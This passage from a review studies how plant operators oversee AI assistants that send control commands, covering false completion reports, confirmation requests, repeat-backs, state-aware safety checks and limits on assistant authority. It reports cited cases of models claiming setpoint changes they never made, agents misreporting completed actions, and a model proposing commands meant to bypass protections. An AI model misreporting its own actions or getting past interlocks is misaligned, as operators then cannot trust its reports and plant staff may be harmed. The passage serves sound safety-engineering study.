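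The Berlin experiments partly support him. The aid gave its conclusion without the evidence, participants had to ask for the readings, and the software never pointed out a contradiction. People who had to find the fault themselves used the same readings successfully. But 11 people in one experiment and five in another opened the contradictory readings and still made a mistake, so making evidence available is not enough.

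While Norman was writing his paper, he took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a flight simulator. The second officer missed the turned wheel despite having read the report of the original incident. Norman thought more alarms would make things worse. He wanted feedback that people would notice without finding it a nuisance, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide it.

His comparison of the two captains was an argument that he still planned to test in a formal experiment. The Berlin group did not compare the same aid with good and poor feedback, so its results cannot show how many of the errors better feedback would have prevented. The two explanations are also compatible, since operators may pay less attention to a reliable machine and a well-designed display may bring their attention back.

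A language model can supply the running commentary that Norman's autopilot lacked, but this helps only if the commentary is based on data from the plant. GLM-5.2 would have sounded much like the attentive first officer when it described five setpoint changes it had never made on the Korean air-handling plant.

### From diagnoses to completion reports

Some researchers doubt that such experiments predict much about real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of process control, prefer to build knowledge from prototypes in complex work settings. They are wary of relying mainly on "models of questionable predictive value".

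Their best-known dispute concerns the "lumberjack effect", the idea that more automation improves performance while it works but makes performance drop further when it fails. They reported a process-control scenario that they think contradicts the effect. Its defenders reply that the simulation and measures were too limited to support that conclusion. The experiment with three amounts of automation partly supports each side. Participants whose aid had carried out the repairs were slightly worse at controlling the plant by hand afterwards, while the other aided groups had improved. However, the first group was no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis.

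The Berlin participants were also paid students with a few days' experience, and most saw only one wrong diagnosis. An experienced operator knows a plant far better, but has years to get used to a reliable system.

The aids in all these experiments gave alarms or diagnostic advice. None reported that it had carried out a command when it had not, so applying the results to "V-101 is closed" is an inference that could overstate or understate the risk. A completion report is easier to check than a diagnosis because the switch and the flow meter are usually enough, and participants checked almost everything when they needed only two readings. But participants judging a diagnosis had an alarm on the screen that stayed red if the repair was wrong, whereas a false "done" arrives when the operator thinks the job is over, and there may be no alarm to reveal the error. Studies with AI assistants come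 closer to that situation.

### Why skipping a check can seem reasonable

Some invented numbers show the operator's side of the matter. Suppose an operator gives 50 commands a shift and one completion report in 500 is false. The expected number of false reports is

50 × 1/500 = 0.1 per shift

or one every ten shifts. This imaginary assistant is much better than the airline and retail agents that Advani studied, where roughly 12 percent of completion messages were probably false. At that rate the operator would get six false reports a shift and would soon stop believing any of them. One in 500 is rare enough to forget about.

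If a check takes 30 seconds, checking all 50 reports takes 25 minutes a shift. Finding each false report would take the operator more than four hours of checking, spread over ten shifts, and all the other checks would confirm what the assistant had reported.

Now suppose the operator checks a fifth of the reports, chosen at random, and that a check always exposes a false one. The number that get through is

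50 × 1/500 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.08 per shift

or one every 12 or 13 shifts. In 50 shifts there would be five false reports, of which the operator would catch one and miss four. If the four caused no obvious trouble, the operator would remember one false report in 2,500 commands and think the assistant five times as reliable as it is. The right comparison is with the 500 reports actually checked, but few people keep that count.

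Checks can also fail, as they did for the people who opened the right readings. If c is the share of reports checked and d the chance that a check exposes a false one, the number that get through each shift is

0.1 × (1 − c × d)

If d is 0.7, which is about the highest value the experiment with 11 failed checks suggests, checking every report would still miss 0.03 false reports per shift, or one every 33 shifts.

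If one report in 500 is false and each check takes 30 seconds, an operator spends a little over four hours checking for every false report caught. The checks are worthwhile if an undetected false report would do more harm than losing those four hours, as it would with an overflowing tank but not with a light left on in a storeroom.

Suppose that five of the 50 commands are as serious as closing V-101, and that false reports are equally likely for all 50. Checking a random fifth of the commands takes ten checks a shift and, even if every check works, misses a serious false report about once in 125 shifts. Checking the five serious commands every time takes five checks a shift and, if every check works, misses no serious false reports.

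## What is known about operators using conversational and AI assistants

The aids in the Berlin experiments gave their diagnoses as fixed messages on a screen. A language-model assistant answers in full sentences and can add reasons and figures. That could make operators check less, because people who talk fluently about a plant usually know it, or more, because many people have caught a chatbot inventing something. The evidence so far comes from studies of AI aids that did not converse and of people supervising language-model agents that work on web pages and computer code.

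### An AI aid in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested four kinds of control-room support on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Ninety-two people took part, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. They had an hour of training, followed by an hour of simulated faults. The researchers split them into four groups of 23:

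- Group 1 had unsorted alarms and paper procedures.
- Group 2 had alarms ranked by priority and paper procedures.
- Group 3 had ranked alarms and procedures on the screen.
- Group 4 had everything group 3 had, plus an AI decision aid.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an aid that detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and listed the recovery steps that applied at the time. It combined an influence diagram (a map of causes and decisions built from expert knowledge) with software that had learned suitable control settings by trial and error. The aid was not a language model, and it never reported on its own actions because the participants operated the controls themselves. The results therefore bear on how people use an AI's advice, and only indirectly on how they would treat an assistant's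 statement that "V-101 is closed".

The table compares group 4 with group 3, which shows what the AI aid added. It covers the 87 participants whose data the researchers analysed.

| Difficulty | Fault | Difference with the AI aid |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Automatic pressure control failed on the methanol tank | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Medium | The tank's main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings, milder consequences |
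| High | A cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor during a flood of alarms | More alarms acknowledged, no other clear difference |

The aid mainly made participants faster. Group 4 also got better grades for "overall performance" in the two easier scenarios, but those grades were based on recovery time. Failure rates did not differ significantly between the two groups in any scenario. In the easiest scenario almost everyone succeeded, so the aid could do little to reduce failures.

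Amazu and colleagues used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the hardest scenario, and the models ranked the groups differently. One gave group 2 the best chance, at 52 percent, and group 4 a 31 percent chance. The other gave group 4 the best chance, at 45 percent, and group 2 a 38 percent chance. Both ranked group 1 last. Each group had just over 20 people, too few to determine whether the AI aid helped or hindered during the alarm flood.

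### Workload, awareness and checking

Abbas and colleagues compared people with and without the aid, using data from 47 participants. These people probably overlap with the 92, so the comparison adds little independent evidence. The aided group reported a lower workload but also scored lower on questions about situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what the plant was doing and what would happen next. The researchers write in the abstract that awareness increased, but their detailed comparison shows a decrease, which they describe as potential. In the alarm flood, the aided group's workload rose and their control settings became less accurate.

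The closest measure of checking is how often participants opened "mimics", the screens that show sections of the plant with their readings. Abbas and colleagues found that people with the aid opened fewer mimics, but Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference between groups 3 and 4 in any scenario. The evidence that the aid reduced checking is therefore weak. People with fewer alarms also have less reason to open mimics.

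Opening more mimics was associated with fewer failures, after adjusting for the scenario, the kind of support, the number of alarms and several other factors. This is consistent with the idea that looking at the plant helps, but more capable participants may also have opened more mimics.

Trust ratings were a poor guide to behaviour here too. One participant preferred the written procedures, departed from the AI's suggestions and failed, but gave the AI a higher trust rating than a participant who had followed it closely. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first participant thought in hindsight that following the AI would have worked better.

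### Not knowing whether an action had worked

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, describes participants' mistakes and complaints. Participants who were unsure of the effects of their actions often concluded that they had achieved nothing. They then abandoned the recommended steps and tried others, some of them wrong. Some procedures made this worse by not stating how long to wait after a control action.

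Operators can therefore err by doubting an action that worked or by trusting one that failed. If V-101 has closed but the flow is still falling, an impatient operator may try to correct a fault that doesn't exist. In the hardest scenario, the doubt was sometimes justified because the manual slider for the cooling water had failed.

Participants complained that they were not told whether their actions had succeeded. The researchers added a message at the end of the test, which participants found helpful, and proposed similar messages after important actions. Wanting this confirmation is understandable, but it also suggests that operators would welcome a message that wrongly reported success.

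These participants did not defer to the AI automatically. Several failed to notice its suggestions at first, and many preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when time was short. When its advice seemed to conflict with the procedure, participants stopped using it. This reluctance may not carry over to a conversational assistant, which would be harder to overlook when it has just answered a direct request.

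### Trust in language models at nuclear plants

*Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a review from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, examines what might lead nuclear plant staff to trust a chat interface that answers questions about the plant. It draws on 41 human-factors papers, of which 21 discuss the system's trustworthiness, nine its performance, six perceived risk and five the operator's skill. Much of this literature is about automation in general. The review includes no experiment, and it states that the particular risks of nuclear operations have not been studied in relation to trust in language models.

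Findings on how risk affects reliance on automation are mixed. In some studies, people in risky situations relied on automation more than on human teammates, while in others higher risk made them use it less. In one study, risk made participants more accurate, but they spent longer verifying the automation's output. For a valve on a filling tank, the added accuracy would be worth the extra time.

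The review adopts a formula from Stanton and Jensen:

T(u, s, a) = f(UTP(u), PST(u, s, a))

Here T is the trust that user u places in a system with characteristics s in context a. UTP is the user's general readiness to trust, and PST is how trustworthy the system seems to that user in that context. Yamani and colleagues suggest calculating s by adding scores for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. A plain sum would let a high privacy score make up for poor truthfulness, but an operator asking whether V-101 is shut needs a truthful answer. Yamani and colleagues leave the weights and the function f to future research.

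The laboratory had human experiments under way in 2025, including one on colour-coding a model's answers. Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, mention tests of user trust in MIRACLE, a small language model that finds and summarises regulatory documents. Their framework separately evaluates whether a model performs its task correctly and whether the finished system works for people doing real work. Good model performance does not guarantee that the system works, because people may ignore a correct answer or accept a false one.

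### People checking the work of language-model agents

More direct evidence comes from office software. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and keeps a written record of its steps, with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

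One participant had a minor version of the V-101 problem while using the agent to order a pizza. The record listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

Other participants had the agent calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted the result anyway. Several people opened the detailed record only if the final answer looked odd. An operator who did the same would miss an invented read-back that matched the request.

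The researchers then tried shorter summaries of the record. Participants spotted 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

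The last study compared the ordinary display with one that combined the checklist and the full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and could use the web freely. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| Measure | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
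| Average time when spotting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more of them. With the display, they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The size of that increase is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to nearly two standard deviations.

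One likely cause is the checklist's green ticks. The ticks came from the agent's own record, so participants saw a tick if the record wrongly listed a requirement as met. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island had a similar weakness. A summary of an assistant's messages about V-101 would help an operator find the claim that the valve is shut, but not check whether it is true.

Plant operators might do better than these participants because they know their equipment, and a flow reading is quicker to check than a set of ticket prices. But they may be handling alarms at the same time, whereas the participants in the last study had about five minutes for each answer and nothing else to do.

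### What users say about agents that misreport their actions

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues studied complaints from people who had handed tasks to AI agents. They gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to pick out and label descriptions of failures, which produced 6,623 excerpts. In 679 of these (10.3 percent), the user said the agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

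The figure does not mean that agents misreport 10.3 percent of their actions. A failure rate would be

false reports / all reports of completed actions

whereas Mittal and colleagues' figure is

excerpts about misreported actions / excerpts about any failure

The second fraction leaves out tasks that went well. If every other kind of complaint halved and misreporting stayed the same, the figure would rise from 10.3 to 18.6 percent, even though agents had become no less honest. People also choose what to post, and they cannot post about a false report they never noticed. The labelling model found only about two thirds of the failures that human reviewers identified in a test sample. Mittal and colleagues say they did not collect the posts to estimate how common failures are. The simulated tests by Advani and others are a better source for that, though they also have limits.

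The complaints do show that people meet this problem in ordinary use. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each rated five of the 23 kinds of failure. The failures they considered most serious tended to be those they thought hardest to notice, including misreported actions. These ratings measure what people expect to notice, which may differ from what they do notice.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to cope. One of them, for example, now reviews the changes an agent has made instead of relying on its summary. But they may also be judging only from the failures they caught.

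### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether plant operators check when a conversational assistant falsely reports that an action is complete, but the search was limited and could have missed one. Companies may also have run private tests.

In the closest field study, 105 engineers built and ran a large demonstration computer network with a chatbot that could send commands to the equipment. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) reports that 85.1 percent of the chatbot's commands ran without syntax errors and that 68.1 percent of the engineers' ratings of its responses were positive. Neither figure measures whether the engineers checked that a command had taken effect.

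Work closer to process plants has had other aims. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) evaluated an assistant for reactor operators by the quality of its answers. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a plan to ask control-room staff at CERN, the European physics laboratory, about trust and workload, but the assistant would at first take no control actions. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant at two gas power plants whose language model was limited to interpreting some questions and explaining evidence that fixed software had retrieved. In the runs described in *Narrow and Deep*, a model invented setpoint changes, but no person wrote to the plant.

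A suitable experiment could use a simulator with three randomly assigned groups, all making the same requests:

- The conversation group gets replies such as "V-101 is now closed and the feed has stopped."
- The status group gets the same claims as a fixed line: "V-101 CLOSED. FEED STOPPED."
- The comparison group learns only that the controller has accepted the command, and has to look for the result.

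All participants would get the same warning that the system can be wrong, and could open the position switch and flow readings with one click each. After about 20 successful commands, V-101 would stick open, and the first two groups would get a false report. The next task would be to open a drain on the feed line, which is safe only if V-101 is shut.

The main measure would be the share of participants who open the drain. The software would also log whether they had opened both readings first, to distinguish people who never looked from those who looked but missed the contradiction. The conversation and status groups would get the same false information, so comparing them would isolate the effect of conversational wording. The comparison group would show how often people make the mistake without a false report.

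Such an experiment would need far more people than most of the studies so far. Suppose the true shares opening the drain are 20 percent in the status group and 40 percent in the conversation group. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

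or about 235 people in all. Giving each person several false reports would reduce the number, but catching the first would probably make people check the rest more carefully.

A longer version with repeated false reports could also reveal whether conversation makes people worse at telling true reports from false ones or just less suspicious of all of them. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* concerns a method for separating the two in people who use language models for nuclear work. If H is the share of false reports that operators reject and F the share of true reports they reject, their ability to tell the difference is

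d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. An operator who rejects 80 percent of false reports and 10 percent of true ones has a d′ of about 2.1. So does one who rejects 50 percent of false reports and 1.7 percent of true ones. The second operator is equally good at telling them apart but needs stronger evidence before rejecting a report, and so lets through more than twice as many false ones.

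Finding more than 200 licensed operators would be difficult. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a similar problem in its research on control-room tasks. It ran three large experiments with novices, then tested the findings on formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. The same sequence would work here. Experiments with students would establish whether conversational wording matters, and a smaller study of experienced operators would show whether the effect persists in people with years of plant experience.

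## Checks before the command is sent

Errors can occur before the command to close V-101 is sent. The assistant may misread the operator's request, the operator may name the wrong valve, or closing the right valve may be unsafe at that moment. Engineers can put checks between the request and the controller to catch such errors, but because these checks run before the command is sent, they cannot show whether V-101 closed.

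### What a confirmation request should contain

Siemens' *Confirming requests*, design guidance for industrial chatbots, advises that a chatbot always confirm a request before changing a system. The chatbot should ask only once, with any warning about the consequences in the same message, because Siemens thinks repeated questions frustrate people and make the chatbot seem to distrust them. The guidance's examples of harm are a badly connected device, a password reset that users weren't told about, and wrong permissions for a user. The confirmation question for a feed valve needs to be more specific.

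The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews control rooms against guidelines that cover on-screen controls in detail. The 2020 edition recommends labelling each control with the component's unique code. The label may also give the type of component and what comes immediately before and after it. When an operator enters a number, the screen should show values to compare it with, such as the actual process value, the current setpoint and the alarm limits. The current edition, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), makes only minor updates to the section on these controls.

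Following this advice, an assistant might ask, "Close V-101, the valve between the feed pump and the tank? It is open now, with 20 cubic metres an hour flowing. Closing it will stop the tank from filling." The valve's description, its current state and the effect of closing it can each expose a different mistake.

| Part of the request | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|
| Device: V-101, between the feed pump and the tank | The operator or the assistant chose the wrong valve |
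| Present value: open, 20 cubic metres an hour | The operator's picture of the plant is out of date, or the address list points to another valve |
| New value: closed | The assistant misread the action |
| Consequence: the tank stops filling | The command will not achieve what the operator wants |

The present value reveals a wrong address only if the two valves are in different positions. If the list points to a valve that is already shut, the request will show V-101 as shut, and an operator who knows that feed is flowing will have a reason to stop.

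The runner should fill in the device and the new value in the confirmation question from the tool call it is about to execute. If the model writes the question freely, the question can name V-101 while the tool call names V-107, and the operator will approve a different command from the one the plant receives. For the same reason, the present value should come from a fresh reading.

The consequence is harder to generate because it depends on how the plant fits together. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) gave a programming assistant a labelled list of a small sorting machine's inputs and outputs, but still had to explain the machine's physical layout. For a valve as important as V-101, an engineer could write the consequence in advance.

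A confirmation request should also show any correction the assistant has made to the command. If an operator types "V-11" and the plant has no such valve, a language model may choose V-101 when the operator meant V-111. The NRC advises against automatically correcting commands to plant equipment, though it accepts automatic correction for actions such as calling up a display. Language models are convenient largely because they correct spelling and guess at meaning, so an assistant that controls equipment has to show its guess or ask the operator.

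The NRC also wants operators to be able to recognise a component on the screen without remembering its code. It lists natural language among the methods that generally rely on memory. An assistant could reduce this reliance by showing V-101 and V-111 on a plant diagram and letting the operator pick one.

### Approval by habit

A confirmation request helps only if the operator thinks before answering. The NRC warns that extra steps lose their effect when people can perform them unconsciously as part of entering a command. The request also comes just after the user has chosen an action, when they are still content with the choice. People who ask to delete the wrong file tend to think about whether to delete it rather than about which file they named. Similarly, an operator who types V-107 but means V-101 may think about whether to close the valve and overlook the wrong number in "Close V-107?"

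The NRC therefore recommends that confirmation steps draw attention to the goal of the action. If V-107 supplies rinse water, the message "This will stop the rinse water" is more likely to alert an operator who meant to stop the raw material.

Frequent confirmation requests strengthen the operator's habit of approving them. If an assistant misinterprets one command in 500, the operator will approve 499 correct requests for each one that should be rejected. The Berlin experiments found that people can open a contradictory reading without registering it, and a familiar question is probably even easier to overlook. Siemens's advice to confirm every request may therefore make operators less careful with the confirmations that matter most, at least where an assistant handles many routine commands.

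The NRC suggests weighing the delay a confirmation causes against the harm from the errors it could prevent, which seems the better policy. Closing V-101 would justify a confirmation request, but changing the scale of a graph would not. For the most serious commands, the NRC recommends requiring deliberate action, such as several steps, though it notes that people can then skip steps or do them out of order. Neither Siemens nor the NRC gives a figure for how often confirmation requests catch mistakes.

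Under management by exception, automation acts unless the operator stops it. Under management by consent, it waits for the operator's approval. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared the two in simulated reactor emergencies. Management by exception produced faster responses in some tasks, but in some scenarios it increased time pressure and workload, particularly when the tasks were simple. Removing the approval step therefore does not reliably make an operator's job easier. It would also let V-101 close if the operator missed the assistant's message about it.

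### How plant staff confirm instructions to each other

People who operate equipment together have long used a similar check, called three-part communication. The sender gives an instruction, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms that the repeat-back is right or gives the instruction again. HPOG's *3-Way Communication*, a fact sheet from the oil and gas industry, recommends it for every instruction. Receivers may use their own words but should repeat equipment names, specific instructions and data exactly. The US Department of Energy's communications standard (DOE, 1992) recommends a word-for-word repeat-back where possible, especially when the instruction involves operating equipment.

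The practice is mandatory for the staff who run North America's electricity grid. *COM-002-4*, a standard from NERC, the body that sets the grid's reliability standards, covers spoken instructions between two people. If the receiver does not respond or has not understood, the sender must take some other action. The standard also requires training and a yearly assessment of how well staff follow the rules. *Communications Reliability Standards*, a 2015 final rule from FERC, the federal energy regulator, approved it.

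In three-part communication with an assistant, the assistant's confirmation request serves as the repeat-back, and the operator's "yes" is the third part. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, an observational study of hospital trauma teams, did not count a bare "yes" or "no" as a repeat-back, because the receiver had to acknowledge the information itself. It labelled reports that a task had been done, such as a drug being given, separately. If an assistant replies "OK" to "close V-101", it could mean either that it has understood the command or that it has carried it out.

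Even trained teams sometimes leave out the repeat-back. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* found the full exchange in 111 of 151 medication orders (73.5 percent) and 13 of 21 blood orders (61.9 percent). The study followed an incident in which an incomplete order led a team to give a patient the wrong type of blood. Software can prompt for confirmation every time, but it cannot make the operator consider the answer.

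Much of the research on these errors comes from aviation, where the repeat-back is called a read-back. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of radio conversation. The most common instructions were to change radio frequency, and these accounted for most of the repeat-back errors. Nearly 2 percent of transmissions were blocked or overlapped with another speaker.

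They also describe an earlier analysis of reported incidents in the same airspace, many involving aircraft that had lost contact. Controllers had given the wrong frequency in 14 percent of the lost-contact cases and had failed to give a new frequency in another 22 percent. Pilot errors, such as misunderstanding or misdialling the frequency, accounted for 13 percent. A repeat-back can catch a misunderstood frequency, but if the controller gave the wrong one, the pilot could repeat it perfectly and the error would remain unless the controller noticed it. These percentages come from reported aviation incidents, and valve commands may go wrong in different proportions.

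The sender also has to listen to the repeat-back. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) reports that repeat-back errors that controllers leave uncorrected are one cause of runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. The equivalent at a plant would be an assistant that mishears "V-101" as "V-107" and asks about V-107, and an operator who says yes without paying attention.

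Typing prevents mishearing. Lennertz and colleagues point out that written messages to pilots avoid repeat-back errors, but a controller can still send the wrong message and a pilot can still misread it. In a typed conversation about V-101, the confirmation request mainly lets the operator check how the assistant interpreted the command and reread what they typed.

A spoken or typed repeat-back shows at most that both sides mean the same valve and the same action. It checks only the first of the six steps from a request to its effect. A field operator can correctly repeat "close V-101" and then find the handwheel seized, just as an assistant can correctly repeat the instruction and then send it to a motor that doesn't work.

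### When the same command can be safe or unsafe

Even when the operator and the assistant agree on a command, the plant may not be ready for it. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, use the example "set machine speed to 100 RPM" for a machine with a light curtain, a set of beams that detects a person reaching into the danger area. The rules allow the command if the beams are clear and other safety conditions are met. If something interrupts the beams, the rules require a speed of zero and so forbid the command.

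Nobody can decide between the two cases from the words alone, and the proof is short. Let σ(c, s) be the right answer to command c when the machine is in state s, and let f(c) be the answer of a checker that reads only the command. Choose two states such that

σ(c, s₁) = allow and σ(c, s₂) = deny

The checker receives the same c both times. If it follows a fixed rule, it gives the same answer f(c) both times and is wrong once. If it answers at random and allows the command with probability q, the expected number of right answers is

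q + (1 − q) = 1

out of two. It could get both right by luck, but if its two answers are independent, the chance is q(1 − q), which is never more than one in four.

This limit applies to every language model, however capable. Giving the model the safety rules does not remove it, because the rules specify what to do when the curtain is interrupted but not whether it is interrupted now. Similarly, if an interlock keeps V-101 open while the feed pump runs, a checker needs data on whether the pump is running.

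Taukoor and colleagues built 15 pairs of cases. Each pair tests the same command in two plant states that require opposite answers. In 12 pairs, the states differ in only one value. For instance, a model should allow "open inlet valve for filling" when the tank is 50 percent full and deny it at 96 percent. A model gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right, so a model that always denies commands scores zero.

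Four models received the command alone, then the command with the rules, and finally the command with both the rules and the plant state. Each model answered every case five times, and its most frequent answer counted. The table shows how many of the 15 pairs each model got right.

| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
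| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three successes without state information were luck, because the models received identical inputs for both halves of the pair and their answers varied from one call to the next.

When models given the state failed on a pair, they always gave the same answer to both halves. Llama 3.1 8B denied 94 percent of cases, including most of the safe ones. Taukoor and colleagues then swapped the states within each pair. Mistral Small 24B correctly reversed both answers in 14 pairs, so it was responding to the values and not just to the added text.

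Ordinary accuracy would have hidden much of this. The full test had 50 cases, 33 of them unsafe. Given only the command, Mistral Small 24B denied all 50 and was right 66 percent of the time, while Mistral 7B allowed all 50 and was right 34 percent. Neither could tell a safe case from an unsafe one, and Mistral 7B would have scored higher if most of the cases had been safe.

A simple program that applied the rules to the state inevitably got all 15 pairs right, because the same rules had determined the expected answers. Its score confirms that the rules and state contained enough information, but not that the rules would keep a real machine safe.

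The models' scores are weak evidence of how current assistants would perform. The models have 7 to 24 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models now available, and a stronger model would probably do better when given the plant state. Taukoor and colleagues wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves, although the filling-station rules came from a real PLC program. The state values were always complete, current and clearly named, and nobody executed any commands, even on a simulator.

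But the study gives good reason to use an ordinary program where the rules are explicit. A program can read the pump's status and apply the rule "do not close V-101 while the pump runs" without a language model's judgement. Even Mistral Small 24B failed on two of the 15 pairs that the program decided correctly.

General safety filters for language models are a poor way to check machine commands. Llama Guard 3, which flags harmful text, flagged none of 28 commands written to test interlocks. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 commands that would be harmless in normal conditions. Neither filter received information about the machine. Some chat interfaces for real equipment have no check at this point. Taukoor and colleagues cite a design in which a language model changes values on a spray-coating machine through OPC UA, with no safety check between the model and the controller.

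The result of a state check can go out of date. If the software finds the feed pump stopped and then waits two minutes for the operator to approve the command, someone may have started the pump in the meantime, so the software should check again after the approval. Even then, the pump could start in the second before the command arrives. Taukoor and colleagues therefore want the controller to keep its own interlocks, which it can evaluate on every scan.

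The earlier check is still useful, because the assistant can explain the problem before anyone relies on the command. The NRC recommends that a system show which action it has blocked and which condition caused the block. It also advises against starting a blocked action automatically once the condition clears. If the assistant refuses to close V-101 because the pump is running, it should not keep the command and send it when the pump stops an hour later, because the operator may need the feed by then.

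A state check will not detect that an operator has named the wrong valve if closing that valve is also safe. If an operator types V-107 by mistake and closing V-107 violates no interlock rule, the command will pass the check, so the assistant still needs to ask the operator to confirm it.

### Limiting what the assistant may do

Engineers can also restrict an assistant's authority in advance. The strictest restriction is to give it no tool for sending commands, as in Emerson's advisory products. The assistant then cannot move valve V-101, even if it is wrong about it. To move the valve, the operator has to use the ordinary control screen, which may show the valve's position and the flow.

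An assistant that only gives advice can still mislead people, as the diagnosis-only aid in the Berlin experiments did. An operator who gets a recommendation in a chat window and enters it on another screen can also pick the wrong valve. The argument for limiting an assistant to advice is therefore strongest when the operator has independent information and enough time to use it.

A plant can give an assistant access in stages, from advice to full control. Kersting and Benndorf define four levels for their programming assistant. The right-hand column below shows a possible equivalent for an assistant that operates V-101.

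| Level | Programming assistant | Possible equivalent for V-101 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers in text only | Answers questions about the valve |
| 2 | Writes control code on request | Drafts the close command |
| 3 | Compiles the code when the engineer starts it | Checks the draft against the rules and the plant's state |
| 4 | Loads the code onto the PLC after the engineer confirms | Sends the command after the operator confirms |

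Staged access lets an operator see a mistake while it is still only text. Kersting and Benndorf have demonstrated this on one machine, which sorts coloured metal discs, but have not yet published a quantitative evaluation. In their example conversation, a person approves every step that affects the equipment, and the assistant loads a program and tells the engineer that the plant is now executing the new sequence. That report goes beyond the assistant's evidence, because the assistant is not yet connected to the PLC's live signals. Kersting and Benndorf list that connection as future work.

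The case for letting an assistant send some commands by itself, known as bounded action, depends on how much harm the worst permitted command could do. A small change to a room's temperature setpoint takes effect slowly, and an operator can reverse it. Requiring approval for each such change would add to the requests that people approve by habit. If software enforces a narrow range, the limit holds however tired or busy the operator is.

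Engineers might let the assistant close valve V-101 but not open it, because an unwanted closure interrupts production, whereas an unwanted opening could overflow the tank. This rule would be reasonable only if the interlock protects the pump and nothing downstream depends on a steady feed. A cooling-water valve might need the opposite rule, because closing it could overheat the equipment it serves.

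The limits have to be enforced outside the model. On the Korean air-handling plant, the safety layer blocked changes that the models attempted but were not permitted to make. An instruction in the model's prompt is much weaker, as another test by Taukoor and colleagues shows. They had Mistral 7B translate commands into controller actions, including 132 commands that were out of range, were meant to bypass a protection or contained an unsupported claim of approval. The model proposed an action for 123 of these. When they added an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, it still proposed an action for 83, including all ten with an unsupported claim of approval.

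A stronger model would probably follow the instruction more often, but a list of permitted commands works even when the model does not follow it. If the list does not include opening V-101, the runner will refuse the command whatever the operator or the model writes. Permitted ranges work the same way for setpoints, and checking them requires no information about the plant's state unless the safe range changes with conditions. The NRC's guidelines cover both fixed limits and limits that depend on the situation.

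Such limits should apply only to the assistant, not to the operator's own controls. The NRC cautions against restricting an operator's authority without a clear safety reason, because a normally undesirable action may sometimes be the only one that works. An operator who needs to open V-101 in an emergency should be able to do so from the ordinary screen.

An assistant limited to a list of permitted commands can still send an unwise one. If closing V-101 is on the list, the assistant can close it at the wrong time or in response to a misread request. The list may also allow two commands that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as closing both the inlet and the outlet of a vessel being heated.

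### What official guidance asks for

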